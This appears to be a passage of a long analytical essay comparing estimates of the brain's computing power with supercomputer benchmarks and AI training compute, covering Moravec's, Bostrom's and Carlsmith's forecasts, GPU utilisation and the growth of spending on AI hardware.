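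Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and put the probability that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%. Some evidence does support a figure as high as 10^21. Researchers have trained a neural network to imitate a single cortical neuron in detail, and Carlsmith estimates that running it takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. Doing this for 10^11 neurons would take 10^21 FLOP/s.

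Carlsmith asks readers not to put much confidence in any of these numbers, and work on the worm *C. elegans* supports his caution. Biologists have had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986, but as of his report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

### How much detail, and what it costs in years

Sandberg and Bostrom got much higher figures in 2008 because they were asking what it takes to copy a brain. They multiplied the number of parts in the model by the FLOP each part needs per time step and by the number of steps per second. The simplest version has 10^13 connections between groups of neurons, at 1 FLOP each and 100 steps per second, for a total of 10^15 FLOP/s. Simulating every neuron's spikes takes 10^15 connections, at 10 FLOP each and 1,000 steps per second. That should make 10^19 FLOP/s, but their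 table has 10^18, as Carlsmith noticed. In an informal poll at their workshop, the consensus was that a working copy would need a level of detail somewhere between neurons' spikes and the cells' metabolism, which would take 10^25 FLOP/s to simulate.

A computer could match a brain without copying it. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by looking at an old one. The number in the old bridge is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

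If computer speed grows exponentially, a tenfold difference between these estimates shifts the forecast date by only a few years, 3.3 if speed doubles every 12 months or 5 if it doubles every 18. Sandberg and Bostrom found that a tenfold increase took 3.7 years for the amount of supercomputing a dollar buys, 3.9 for the speed of supercomputers and 6.4 for ordinary computers. The table uses the range from 3.3 to 5 years.

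| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second | Years after a machine reaches 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | 0 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | More likely than not to be enough | 10^15 | 3–5 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between cortical columns | 10^16 | 7–10 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Signals at synapses | 10^17 | 10–15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Copy of each neuron's spikes | 10^18 | 13–20 |
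| Carlsmith, 2020 | Less than 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 23–35 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Copy of electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 | 27–40 |

The fastest supercomputer took 13 years to get from Moravec's estimate of 10^14 to Bostrom's of 10^17, in the middle of the predicted range. A forecaster who used the lower figure when the higher one was correct would have been 13 years early, which is a real but modest error for an estimate that was off by a factor of 1,000.

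The choice of estimate affects the cost much more. Grace calculated that in 2015 enough hardware to run a brain cost between $3 an hour, using Moravec's estimate, and $1 trillion an hour, using the estimate for simulating the cells' metabolism. If Moravec was right and hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

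A computer also has to move numbers between its parts, and on many large jobs this takes longer than the arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains and computers by traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The unit comes from the Graph 500 benchmark, in which a computer builds a huge random network of points and links, starts at one point, and follows the links outwards to the rest. Its score is the number of links it follows per second.

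In the brain, the links are synapses, and each signal that crosses one counts as a traversal. AI Impacts multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 signals per second and got between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best computer on Graph 500 in November 2014, Sequoia at the Livermore laboratory, scored 2.3 × 10^13, near the bottom of that range. Someone following Graph 500 would have concluded that computers were only just catching up with the brain, even though the Linpack leader was already more than 300 times as fast as Moravec's estimate of the brain.

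This estimate is less independent of the others than it looks, since it uses the same kind of synapse count and firing rate as Carlsmith. It doesn't require guessing how many FLOP correspond to a signal. But it assumes that following a link in the benchmark is equivalent to passing on a signal in the brain, even though each neuron has thousands of connections and the benchmark's nodes have an average of 32.

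### Running a mind and training one

If Moravec's estimate was exactly right, Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s in October 2005, was fast enough to run a human-level program in real time. But somebody still had to produce that program, and no estimate of the brain's speed shows how many FLOP it would take to train it.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion weights, so at two FLOP per weight it needs about 350 billion FLOP to produce one token (a word or part of a word). Blue Gene/L had the raw speed to produce more than 700 tokens per second. Even ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer in 1997, had the raw speed for nearly four per second, which is about the pace of human speech.

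GPT-3 was well short of human-level AI, but training it took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI used 300 billion tokens of text, at about six FLOP per weight for each token. Blue Gene/L would have needed 38 years for this, even if it had kept up its Linpack speed throughout and done nothing else. If it had started in October 2005, it would have finished in early 2044.

Training a neural network normally takes far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

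Brains also need computation to learn. Thirty years is a little under a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10^14 operations per second performs about 10^23 operations by the age of thirty. At 10^15 per second, it performs about 10^24. GPT-3's training total falls between the two. The amounts of computation are comparable, but this doesn't mean that GPT-3 learned as much as a thirty-year-old.

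The comparison shows that the forecasters' argument did not account for learning time. A computer that matches a brain in speed and learning efficiency will take as long as a brain to reach an adult's abilities. On Moravec's estimate, Blue Gene/L could have done thirty years of learning in eleven and a half years, but if the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the same learning would have taken 115 years.

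At Moravec's estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s, 10^23 operations would take about 30 years. AI researchers can't wait that long, because they find out what works by training many versions. Finishing in three months would require about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 120 times Moravec's estimate. At the growth rates that forecasters assumed, this adds another seven to ten years to the forecast. The actual delay depends on how long and how often someone is willing to tie up the machine, which nobody can work out from the brain.

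### What the forecasters expected of learning

The forecasters had considered learning. Bostrom blamed backpropagation for the steep rise in training time as networks grew, and expected researchers to replace it with the brain's learning rules, of which there might be "as few as two or three". He thought the machine could then learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and the objects around it, with cameras and microphones for input.

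He also had evidence that a few general rules might be enough. In one experiment, researchers rerouted the visual nerves of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that part began responding to visual features. If the cortex can learn a job it didn't evolve to do, perhaps programmers don't need to copy much inborn structure.

On this view, learning needs little extra hardware. Carlsmith's best guess supports this claim, putting learning within the same range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s as the brain's ordinary signalling. But a machine that learns like a child, at a child's speed, would still need years to learn. Bostrom thought in 1997 that neuroscientists were "not very far" from knowing the brain's learning rules, but in 2020 Carlsmith found no consensus on how the brain learns.

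Moravec had said that human intuition needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson asked him whether faster computers would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec replied that computing power was the main limit for the moment, but that other bottlenecks would appear if, for example, a few researchers suddenly received 100 teraops (10^14 operations per second), his estimate of the brain's computing power.

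Moravec also came closest to describing what happened. In the same chapter as the retina calculation, he predicted that "big computers at the factory", perhaps supercomputers with 1,000 times the power of the machine inside a robot, would work through large sets of training examples. The factory would then copy the results into any number of robots with modest processors. A thousand times 10^14 is 10^17, and at that speed GPT-3's training would take 36 days.

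He never made a forecast from this. His dates are for the $1,000 computer inside the robot, and he gave no total for the training and no date for the factory machine. Copying also undermines his objection to using a supercomputer for AI, because the factory pays for the training only once, however many robots it sells.

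## Benchmark speed, usable speed and the move to AI chips

The fourth premise of the forecasters' argument is that an AI program can use the speed a computer reaches on its benchmark, but Moravec knew from experience that this could be badly wrong.

In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, a supercomputer with thousands of tiny processors linked in a grid. He tried to run one of his robot programs on a model with 4,096 processors. The program turned sensor readings into a map by repeatedly lining up two grids of data in different ways, and each time the processors had to pass numbers to one another over slow links. Moravec told Hanson that he tried half a dozen versions and never got more than about 40 MIPS, or roughly 10,000 instructions per second from each processor. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS, so two of them would have been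 as fast. Other users had the same experience, and the Connection Machines in AI laboratories got very little use.

### Why Linpack flatters a machine

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch them from memory, which usually takes far longer than the multiplication. A program therefore runs near a chip's peak speed only if it does a lot of arithmetic with each number it fetches. Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), each 1,000 by 1,000, takes two billion operations on two million numbers, or a thousand operations per number. Adding two lists of a million numbers takes only half an operation per number. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) distinguishes compute-bound work, which is limited by the speed of arithmetic, from memory-bound work, which is limited by the speed of moving data.

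Linpack is compute-bound (limited by arithmetic speed) because nearly all of its work is multiplying large matrices. Matrix multiplication is a smaller part of most scientific programs. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026) examined eleven scientific applications and benchmarks and found only one in which 64-bit matrix multiplication dominated. AI Impacts quotes John Gustafson, then a director at Intel Labs, who said manufacturers had made 64-bit arithmetic so fast that its speed was "almost completely irrelevant" for predicting how the full range of programs would perform.

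A newer benchmark, HPCG, shows how large the gap can be. It also solves simultaneous equations, but each equation contains only a few of the unknowns, as in a weather model where the air at one point depends directly only on the air next to it. The computer therefore does very little arithmetic with each number before it needs another. LineShine ranks first on HPCG too, but its 22 petaflop/s is only 1% of its Linpack score (TOP500, *HPCG*, 2026). Japan's Fugaku, ninth on Linpack, is third on HPCG with 16 petaflop/s, or 3.6% of its Linpack score.

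If human-level AI had needed programs like HPCG, a forecaster relying on Linpack would have overestimated usable speed by a factor of about 100, an error of seven to ten years at the growth rates of the time.

Links between chips can limit speed even more than memory does. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a neural network with 250 million weights, which fill a gigabyte. A graphics card could calculate the adjustments to all of them for one training image in milliseconds, but sending those adjustments to another computer over an ordinary office network took at least eight seconds. The researchers bought InfiniBand, a type of network made for supercomputers, which could send them in about a seventh of a second at its top speed.

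### How much of the peak AI training gets

Utilisation is the share of a machine's theoretical peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. For a language model, developers calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOP that training needs per token, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed.

The AI company Reflection published unusually complete figures in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its Beam model uses 23.4 billion weights for each token, which at six FLOP per weight comes to 140 billion FLOP per token. Reflection did the main part of the training on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, each with a peak of 2,250 teraflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Once the run was stable, utilisation was 21%, or about 3,400 tokens per second on each chip.

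The average was only 18%, because the system took a while to regain full speed after each of the 103 restarts in three weeks. Reflection also found that 77% of the time went into training steps that it kept. The rest went to failures, lost work and other uses of the machines. Together, these figures mean that the run averaged about 1.9 exaflop/s, or about 14% of the chips' combined peak of 13.8 exaflop/s.

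Training on longer texts was even less efficient, with utilisation of 13.7% for passages of about 32,000 tokens and 7.7% for passages of about 512,000. Beam's design probably contributes to the low utilisation. It uses a small fraction of its 501 billion weights for each token, so the chips have to move a lot of data relative to the arithmetic they do.

Other recent runs are in a similar range:

- *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% and a best of 31% on up to 512 chips.
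- *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports about 20% for small language models on MareNostrum 5, a Spanish supercomputer.
- *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a video model that got 26% on 256 chips, or 33% if one also counts calculations that the chips repeated to save memory.

Some developers do better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises aiming for more than 40% of peak speed, and lists Google's PaLM language model at 46% on 6,144 of the company's own chips. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports about 60%, but the developers did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits and compared the result with the chip's 16-bit peak. The chip's 8-bit peak is twice as high, and using it would make the figure about 30%. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured only 1.43% for a model that recommends videos.

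Even the peak speed used in these calculations isn't always reliable. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that one NVIDIA card reached only three quarters of its advertised speed on a single large matrix multiplication, while another reached 108%.

For large language models, the fourth premise is moderately wrong. They typically run at between a fifth and a half of a machine's peak speed, while Linpack runs at around 80% of peak on LineShine. If Blue Gene/L had trained GPT-3 at 21% of its peak, the job would have taken about 130 years instead of 38. At the growth rates of the time, hardware progress would have made up that difference in only about two or three years.

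### Why neural networks suit graphics chips

Neural networks are much closer to Linpack than Moravec's robot program was, though this depends on how one runs them. With a single example, the chip fetches each weight for just one multiplication and one addition, so the work is memory-bound, like HPCG.

During training, however, many examples are available at once, so the chip can process them in batches. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) used batches of 192. The chip can then use each weight it fetches for all 192 examples, which gives 384 operations per weight fetched instead of two. It does this by multiplying a matrix of weights by a matrix of examples.

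The many multiplications in this calculation don't depend on one another, so thousands of them can happen at once. Graphics processors, or GPUs, are good at this because video games have to work out the colours of a million or more pixels many times a second, with much the same calculation for each. An ordinary processor uses a large part of its area for control circuits and a cache of recently used data, which help it get through one complicated sequence of instructions quickly. GPU designers give most of that area to arithmetic. The GeForce GTX 280 that Raina and his colleagues used had 240 simple cores, compared with two in the ordinary processor they tested it against, and its memory was several times faster.

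Copying data between the card and the rest of the computer was slow. Raina and colleagues report that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5% of that time going to the calculation and the rest to copying. The 0.5% can't be right, since it would mean the card ran at 20 teraflop/s, about twenty times what researchers got from a good card in 2012. But copying was a real bottleneck, and Raina and colleagues solved it by keeping all the weights in the card's own memory throughout training and sending over the examples in large blocks.

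### Three experiments on cheap hardware

The 2009 experiment compared the card with a dual-core processor on networks of four sizes. The card was 13 times as fast on the smallest network and 73 times as fast on the largest, which had 45 million weights. On the largest, it processed a million examples in 29 minutes instead of 35 hours. A four-layer network with about 100 million weights took around a day to train instead of several weeks. Comparable networks in earlier papers had fewer than 4 million weights.

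The paper attributes the larger speedups to the card's efficiency on large matrices, but its timings suggest that they came mainly from the ordinary processor slowing down on larger networks. Between the second-smallest network and the largest, the card's time per weight fell by only 13%, while the ordinary processor's almost quadrupled. On another type of network, with many small matrices, the card was only about ten times as fast as the processor. So the speedup from a GPU varies even among neural networks.

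This is very likely the paper that Legg mentioned in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* at the end of that year.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, which won that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so they put half of it on each, and the halves exchanged results only at certain layers. A desktop computer with two gaming cards was far too slow for the TOP500.

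Google researchers had meanwhile tried using large numbers of ordinary processors. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), Quoc Le and colleagues trained a network for three days on still images from YouTube videos, using 1,000 computers with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Although the images had no labels, the network developed individual neurons that responded to faces or cats.

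A year later Coates and colleagues repeated the experiment at a similar scale on three computers with four gaming cards each. Their network had 1.8 billion weights, and its best face-detecting neuron told faces from other images with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for guessing. With 16 such computers they could train a network of 11 billion weights in about three days.

Their first program ran at 300 gigaflop/s on cards that could do more than 1,000, because each neuron took input from only a small patch of the image, which broke the calculation into scattered pieces. They then grouped the neurons into blocks, with every neuron in a block using the same patch. This turned the scattered pieces into ordinary matrix multiplications, and the main calculations ran at 700 to 890 gigaflop/s. Developers still design networks around what GPUs can run quickly. Reflection, for example, chose the size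 of one component of Beam partly because fast GPU software already existed for that size.

The larger network in the experiment performed worse than the smaller one. Its best neurons scored 86.5% on faces and 69% on cats, compared with 88% and 73% for the smaller network. Cheap hardware had made it possible to train networks that size, but Coates and his colleagues wrote that new algorithms might be necessary to make use of them.

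### Shorter numbers and chips made for AI

Gaming cards already worked mainly with 32-bit numbers, and later AI chips gained more speed by using shorter ones. Training can tolerate the rounding errors because each step changes the weights only slightly, and over many steps most of the errors cancel out.

Using shorter number formats has limits. Reflection used 16-bit numbers for most of Beam's calculations but kept a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, because many changes to the weights are so small that they would otherwise be lost to rounding. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles a recent chip's rated speed, but in *SS-HSDP* (2026) it made training from less than 1% to 18.5% faster, depending on the model. For one model, converting numbers to the shorter format could use up the time that the faster arithmetic saved.

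Google began using its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit or TPU, in its data centres in 2015. The first version had a grid of 65,536 small multipliers that worked on 8-bit numbers and passed results directly to their neighbours, so the chip rarely had to go back to memory. It could only run networks that had already been trained, but later versions could also do the training. In 2017 NVIDIA gave its GPUs tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in a single step.

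HPL-MxP, the version of Linpack that allows short numbers, rewards these circuits. The computer first solves the equations roughly in low precision, then corrects the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives results on all three tests for the four fastest machines:

| Machine | Linpack (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (petaflop/s) |
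|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 7,920 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 16,700 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 11,400 |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 11,600 |

LineShine ranks first on two of the three tests but last of these four machines on HPL-MxP, the test closest to AI training. There is no standard factor for converting one score into another. The HPL-MxP score is 3.6 times the Linpack score for LineShine, 11.5 times for Aurora and 24.4 times for CHIE-4, which is owned by the Japanese company SoftBank.

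Chip designers can also improve a chip for AI by removing 64-bit circuits. NVIDIA rates its GB200 rack, which has 72 GPUs, at 2,880 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 720 petaflop/s in 4-bit arithmetic. It rates the next version, the GB300, at 100 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, lower by a factor of 29, and 1,080 petaflop/s in 4-bit arithmetic, higher by half. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) describes this as a direct trade of 64-bit speed for 4-bit speed.

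The GPUs that trained Beam have a combined 64-bit peak of about 8.5 petaflop/s, roughly the score of the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2011. Judging the cluster by that figure would make it seem fifteen years out of date, but the GPUs' 16-bit peak is about 1,600 times as high.

Chipmakers still build 64-bit speed into some AI chips. In June NVIDIA (2026) announced racks for scientific users, based on its newer Vera Rubin chips, with 5 petaflop/s of 64-bit speed from up to 144 GPUs. That is about 35 teraflop/s per GPU, close to the GB200's 40. AMD plans to release a chip in 2027 that it expects to be 8.7 times as fast as Vera Rubin in 64-bit arithmetic. A chip's 64-bit speed now depends largely on which customers it is for, so it is a poor guide to what the chip can do for AI.

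### The 1998 argument about special hardware

Moravec had expected AI to run on cheap general-purpose computers. In the same set of comments as Hanson, a systems architect called Dan Clemmensen questioned this. He agreed that special hardware had usually been more trouble than it was worth, but he thought Deep Blue might be an exception, since it combined an ordinary computer with special chips for judging chess positions. He guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's 256 position evaluators. For less than $6,000, then, one could give a good desktop computer the same power, and reprogram it for things other than chess. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed. (By Moravec's figures it didn't quite, since Deep Blue was thirty times too slow.)

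Moravec argued against special hardware because it took too long to develop. Robotics groups had repeatedly built special machines for vision, and they always needed about five years to get the hardware and its software working properly. By then, ordinary computers could do the same job for less. This was a good argument as long as ordinary processors kept improving quickly. If they double in speed every 18 months, they become about ten times as fast in five years, so a special machine that starts out less than ten times as fast is obsolete by the time it works.

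He conceded to Clemmensen that there were two exceptions, modems and graphics hardware, but thought that even there the advantage "may be fleeting". Motorola was already leaving the hardware modem business because ordinary processors could do the work in software.

Moravec was right about modems but wrong about graphics, largely because single processors stopped getting faster at the old rate. By 2009, as Raina and colleagues noted, power limits had begun to constrain clock speeds, and manufacturers were adding cores instead. In a comment under his 2009 forecast, Legg explained that the energy a processor uses rises with the square of its clock speed, so 100 cores at a tenth of the speed use about as much energy as one fast core. They can do ten times as much work if the program divides into enough independent pieces. Neural networks do, so a GPU's lead over ordinary processors didn't disappear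 after five years.

GPUs also had a market that the Connection Machine lacked. Video game players paid for better graphics chips year after year, and AI researchers could buy the same chips in shops. NVIDIA's CUDA software, which let programmers use the cards for general calculation, shortened the wait for working tools that Moravec had complained about. Unlike a chess chip, a chip that multiplied matrices quickly stayed useful when researchers changed their methods, because many kinds of neural network depend on matrix multiplication.

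Clemmensen correctly predicted that ordinary computers would send their heaviest calculations to specialised chips, but he expected those chips to use reprogrammable logic, which never became the main hardware for AI. AI later became a big enough business to pay for chips designed for it, and the companies that bought them had little use for 64-bit arithmetic.

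## Computing that existed and computing spent on AI

The forecasters' third premise was that AI researchers would get to use the fastest computers soon after they appeared. Moravec had abandoned this premise by the mid-1980s. In March 1998, Hanson pressed him on what his view implied.

### Whose computer sets the pace?

Moravec had argued that AI made no progress for thirty years because its researchers' computers got no faster. The field's pioneers used 1 MIPS supercomputers in 1960, and a typical AI workstation in 1990 also ran at 1 MIPS. Hanson asked whether he meant that progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one any AI researcher could use. If it depended on the typical computer, one could speed up AI by firing most of the researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the largest, Moravec still needed to show how fast that computer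 had been between 1960 and 1990.

Moravec replied that AI researchers had never had the money. All the millions they had spent on computers over the decades wouldn't have bought one serious supercomputer, let alone paid for its upkeep. Only a handful existed, and most of them were at the laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or at the National Security Agency, which used them to break codes. Even the national weather service used cheaper machines. Chess programmers did get time on some very fast computers, but only while the manufacturers were testing them before shipment to the weapons laboratories.

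He added, as a smaller reason, that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need more computing power.

Moravec calculated that taking the computers from 99% of AI sites and giving them to the remaining 1% would give each of those sites 100 times the computing power, putting them about seven years ahead. But he thought the political fallout would cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's reasoning, this would still be worthwhile, since a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers would give each of them ten times as much.

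A few days later, Moravec offered a simple model. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Total spending stays at $200 million a year, however many researchers share it.

| Researchers | Computing power per researcher | Year the hardware is ready |
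|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times as much | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times as much | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times as much | 14 |

(Moravec seems to have forgotten the salaries he saved. Firing half the researchers would pay for three times as much computing for each of the others, not twice, but this moves the date by less than a year.)

Firing 99% of the field would bring the hardware forward by only six years, and Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in the time left. He wrote that progress depended partly on luck, and luck on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson answered that the model needed a formula for how many discoveries a given number of researchers would make with a given amount of computing. Without one, the best plan might be to stop all research, wait until the hardware was cheap and then hire millions of people.

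The assumption of a fixed budget failed. If spending on computers had doubled every year while prices halved, each researcher's computing power would have quadrupled annually, and the hardware would have been ready in year 10 without anyone losing a job. Something close to this happened later. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.9 a year between 2019 and 2025. The most expensive, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $7 billion, or 35 times Moravec's annual budget for the whole field.

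Moravec anticipated a possible source of the money, writing that "Maybe Microsoft or someone else" would give its researchers far more computing power. Microsoft later built the machines on which OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### Training runs on the fastest machine

One way to test the premise is to calculate how long the fastest supercomputer of the day would have needed to train well-known AI systems. For each system, this is its training compute divided by the supercomputer's Linpack score.

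| AI system | Training compute (FLOP) | Fastest machine at the time | Linpack speed (petaflop/s) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 1998 | 2.5 × 10^12 | ASCI Red | 0.001338 | 2 seconds |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | Titan | 17.59 | 28 seconds |
| GPT, 2018 | 8 × 10^19 | Summit | 122.3 | 11 minutes |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.14 × 10^23 | Fugaku | 442 | 8 days |
| GPT-4, trained in 2022 | 2 × 10^25 | Frontier | 1,102 | 7 months |
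| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | El Capitan | 1,809 | 9 years |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | LineShine | 2,198 | Under 17 months |

The total computing used to train early networks is easy to estimate. Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T built a network called LeNet-5 to read handwritten digits. It had about 340,000 connections, and they trained it on 60,000 images, up to 20 times each. At six FLOP per connection for each image, training took about 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP. This took two or three days on a single processor.

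The two gaming cards that trained AlexNet had a combined peak of about 3.2 teraflop/s and ran for five to six days. If they averaged a third of that peak, they did about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI used the same method to estimate the computing for its first GPT model, which it trained for a month on eight graphics cards.

The later totals are much less certain. OpenAI has never published a total for GPT-4, and the usual outside estimate relies on leaked reports of about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their peak speed. The figure for xAI's Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how much computing goes into AI. Grok 4's training run is the largest the group knows of.

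Outside estimates can also err consistently in one direction. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had usually been too high (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He was writing only about Anthropic's models, but the estimate for Grok 4 could also be two or three times too high. El Capitan would then need three or four years instead of nine, which is still far too long.

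The bigger problem with the table is that Linpack scores are for 64-bit arithmetic, so the last column makes recent supercomputers look slower at training language models than they are. Pilz and colleagues put Frontier's 16-bit peak at 14.4 exaflop/s, and their comparison of El Capitan with Colossus implies about 44 exaflop/s for El Capitan. If training achieves 40% of the peak, as they assume, Frontier could have trained GPT-4 in about six weeks and El Capitan could have trained Grok 4 in about eleven months.

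These corrections are large, but they don't change the pattern. Between AlexNet and Grok 4, the training compute of leading AI systems rose about a billionfold, while the top Linpack score rose about a hundredfold.

### A computer that nobody needed

In 2012, the fastest supercomputer, Titan at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, could have done the arithmetic to train more than a million AlexNets in a year. Access to such a machine was not what held AI back, because the University of Toronto researchers who built AlexNet lacked both the data and the methods to turn that much computing into a much better network.

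The same laboratory's next machine, Summit, is an even better example because it had AI chips. It topped the list in June 2018 with 27,648 NVIDIA V100s and a 16-bit peak of about 3.5 exaflop/s. At 40% of that peak, it could have done all of GPT-3's training in under three days, two years before OpenAI published the model. In practice it would have taken longer, since nobody had yet written software to spread such a network over that many chips. Summit's owners were using it for science instead.

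The fastest known machine suitable for AI belonged to a government in every year from 2019 to 2023, according to the 16-bit peak speeds that Pilz and colleagues collected. It was first Summit, then China's Sunway OceanLight, then Frontier. Companies were already training the leading AI systems on smaller machines.

AI researchers had to wait for the speeds the forecasters cared about, though the wait seems to have shrunk between 2011 and 2022. The processor cores that Google used for its cat-detecting network in 2011 probably had a combined peak a little above 10^14 FLOP/s, assuming about 10 gigaflop/s per core. That was six years after Blue Gene/L reached 10^14, and universities waited longer. If OpenAI trained GPT-3 within a month, it must have sustained at least 10^17 FLOP/s by 2020, two years after Summit reached that speed. By the leaked figures, the GPT-4 run averaged about 2.4 × 10^18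 FLOP/s in 2022, the year Frontier passed 10^18.

The delay therefore shrank from six years to two and then to nothing, although the AI systems did not need such precise arithmetic. Bostrom's allowance of up to ten years was sensible. But AI laboratories overtook government machines by spending more, whereas he had pictured them catching up slowly as prices fell.

### Two growth rates

The change is easier to see in the growth rates. The rates for the fastest machine come from TOP500 scores, and the others come from several attempts to measure how much computing AI used.

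| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine on Linpack | 1993–2008 | 1.9 times | 13 months |
| Fastest machine on Linpack | 2008–2018 | 1.6 times | 17 months |
| Fastest machine on Linpack | 2018–2026 | 1.4 times | 23 months |
| Training compute, notable systems | Before 2010 | 1.5 times | 20 months |
| Training compute, notable systems | 2010–2022 | 4 times | 6 months |
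| Training compute, largest runs | 2012–2018 | 12 times | 3.4 months |
| Training compute, leading language models | Since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, estimated the training compute of 123 notable AI systems. Until about 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law. After that, it doubled in less than half the time, as researchers moved to deep neural networks and graphics cards. Sevilla's team dated a third era from late 2015, when companies began training a separate class of very large models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time.

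So before 2010, peak speed on the TOP500 list grew faster than the computing used for AI. Peak speed doubled every 13 months and AI computing every 20, a difference that adds up to a factor of 20 to 30 over fifteen years. The rise in the time needed, from 2 seconds for LeNet-5 to 28 for AlexNet, is weak evidence against this because they are only two systems, and AlexNet came just after the turning point and used an unusually large amount of computing for its day.

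Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez made the new trend famous in OpenAI's 2018 *AI and Compute*. They found that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go. Doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

Researchers were learning to use hardware that they could already have bought. The chips themselves had not become 300,000 times faster in five years. According to Amodei and Hernandez, most of the notable results between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight graphics cards, and the large results over the next two years used 10 to 100. The computing used for AI can grow much faster than the hardware improves, but only until researchers are using all the hardware they can get.

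The trend later slowed. If the largest training runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the leading model of mid-2025 would have taken about 3 × 10^31 FLOP to train, more than 50,000 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the current growth rate as a factor of five a year, slower than in the period OpenAI studied but still far faster than any growth in the history of the TOP500.

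Part of the growth in computing spent on AI comes from longer training runs, which a ranking of machines by speed doesn't measure. Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training a leading language model has risen by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. This growth is limited because a developer who starts a very long run will finish with outdated chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months.

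That limit gives a rough date for when the fastest supercomputer became too slow to train a leading AI system. At its Linpack speed, Frontier could have trained GPT-4 within nine months, but El Capitan could not have trained Grok 4 in that time. Even at 16-bit speeds, El Capitan would have missed the limit by a couple of months. The fastest machine on the list could therefore have trained a leading AI system until some point between 2022 and 2025, although the computing used to train AI had been growing faster than the list's speeds since about 2010. A forecaster who dated the crossover to 2012 would be about ten years too early.

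### The machines that AI companies built

Since no public list covers AI companies' machines properly, Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset of about 500 systems. They counted a computer as an AI supercomputer if it had chips suited to AI training, was on a single site and, when it started operating, was at least 1% as fast as the leading system. Their software searched the web in 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025 and used a language model to find the names of possible machines on more than 20,000 websites. They checked these by hand and added others from the TOP500 and Epoch AI's records of training runs.

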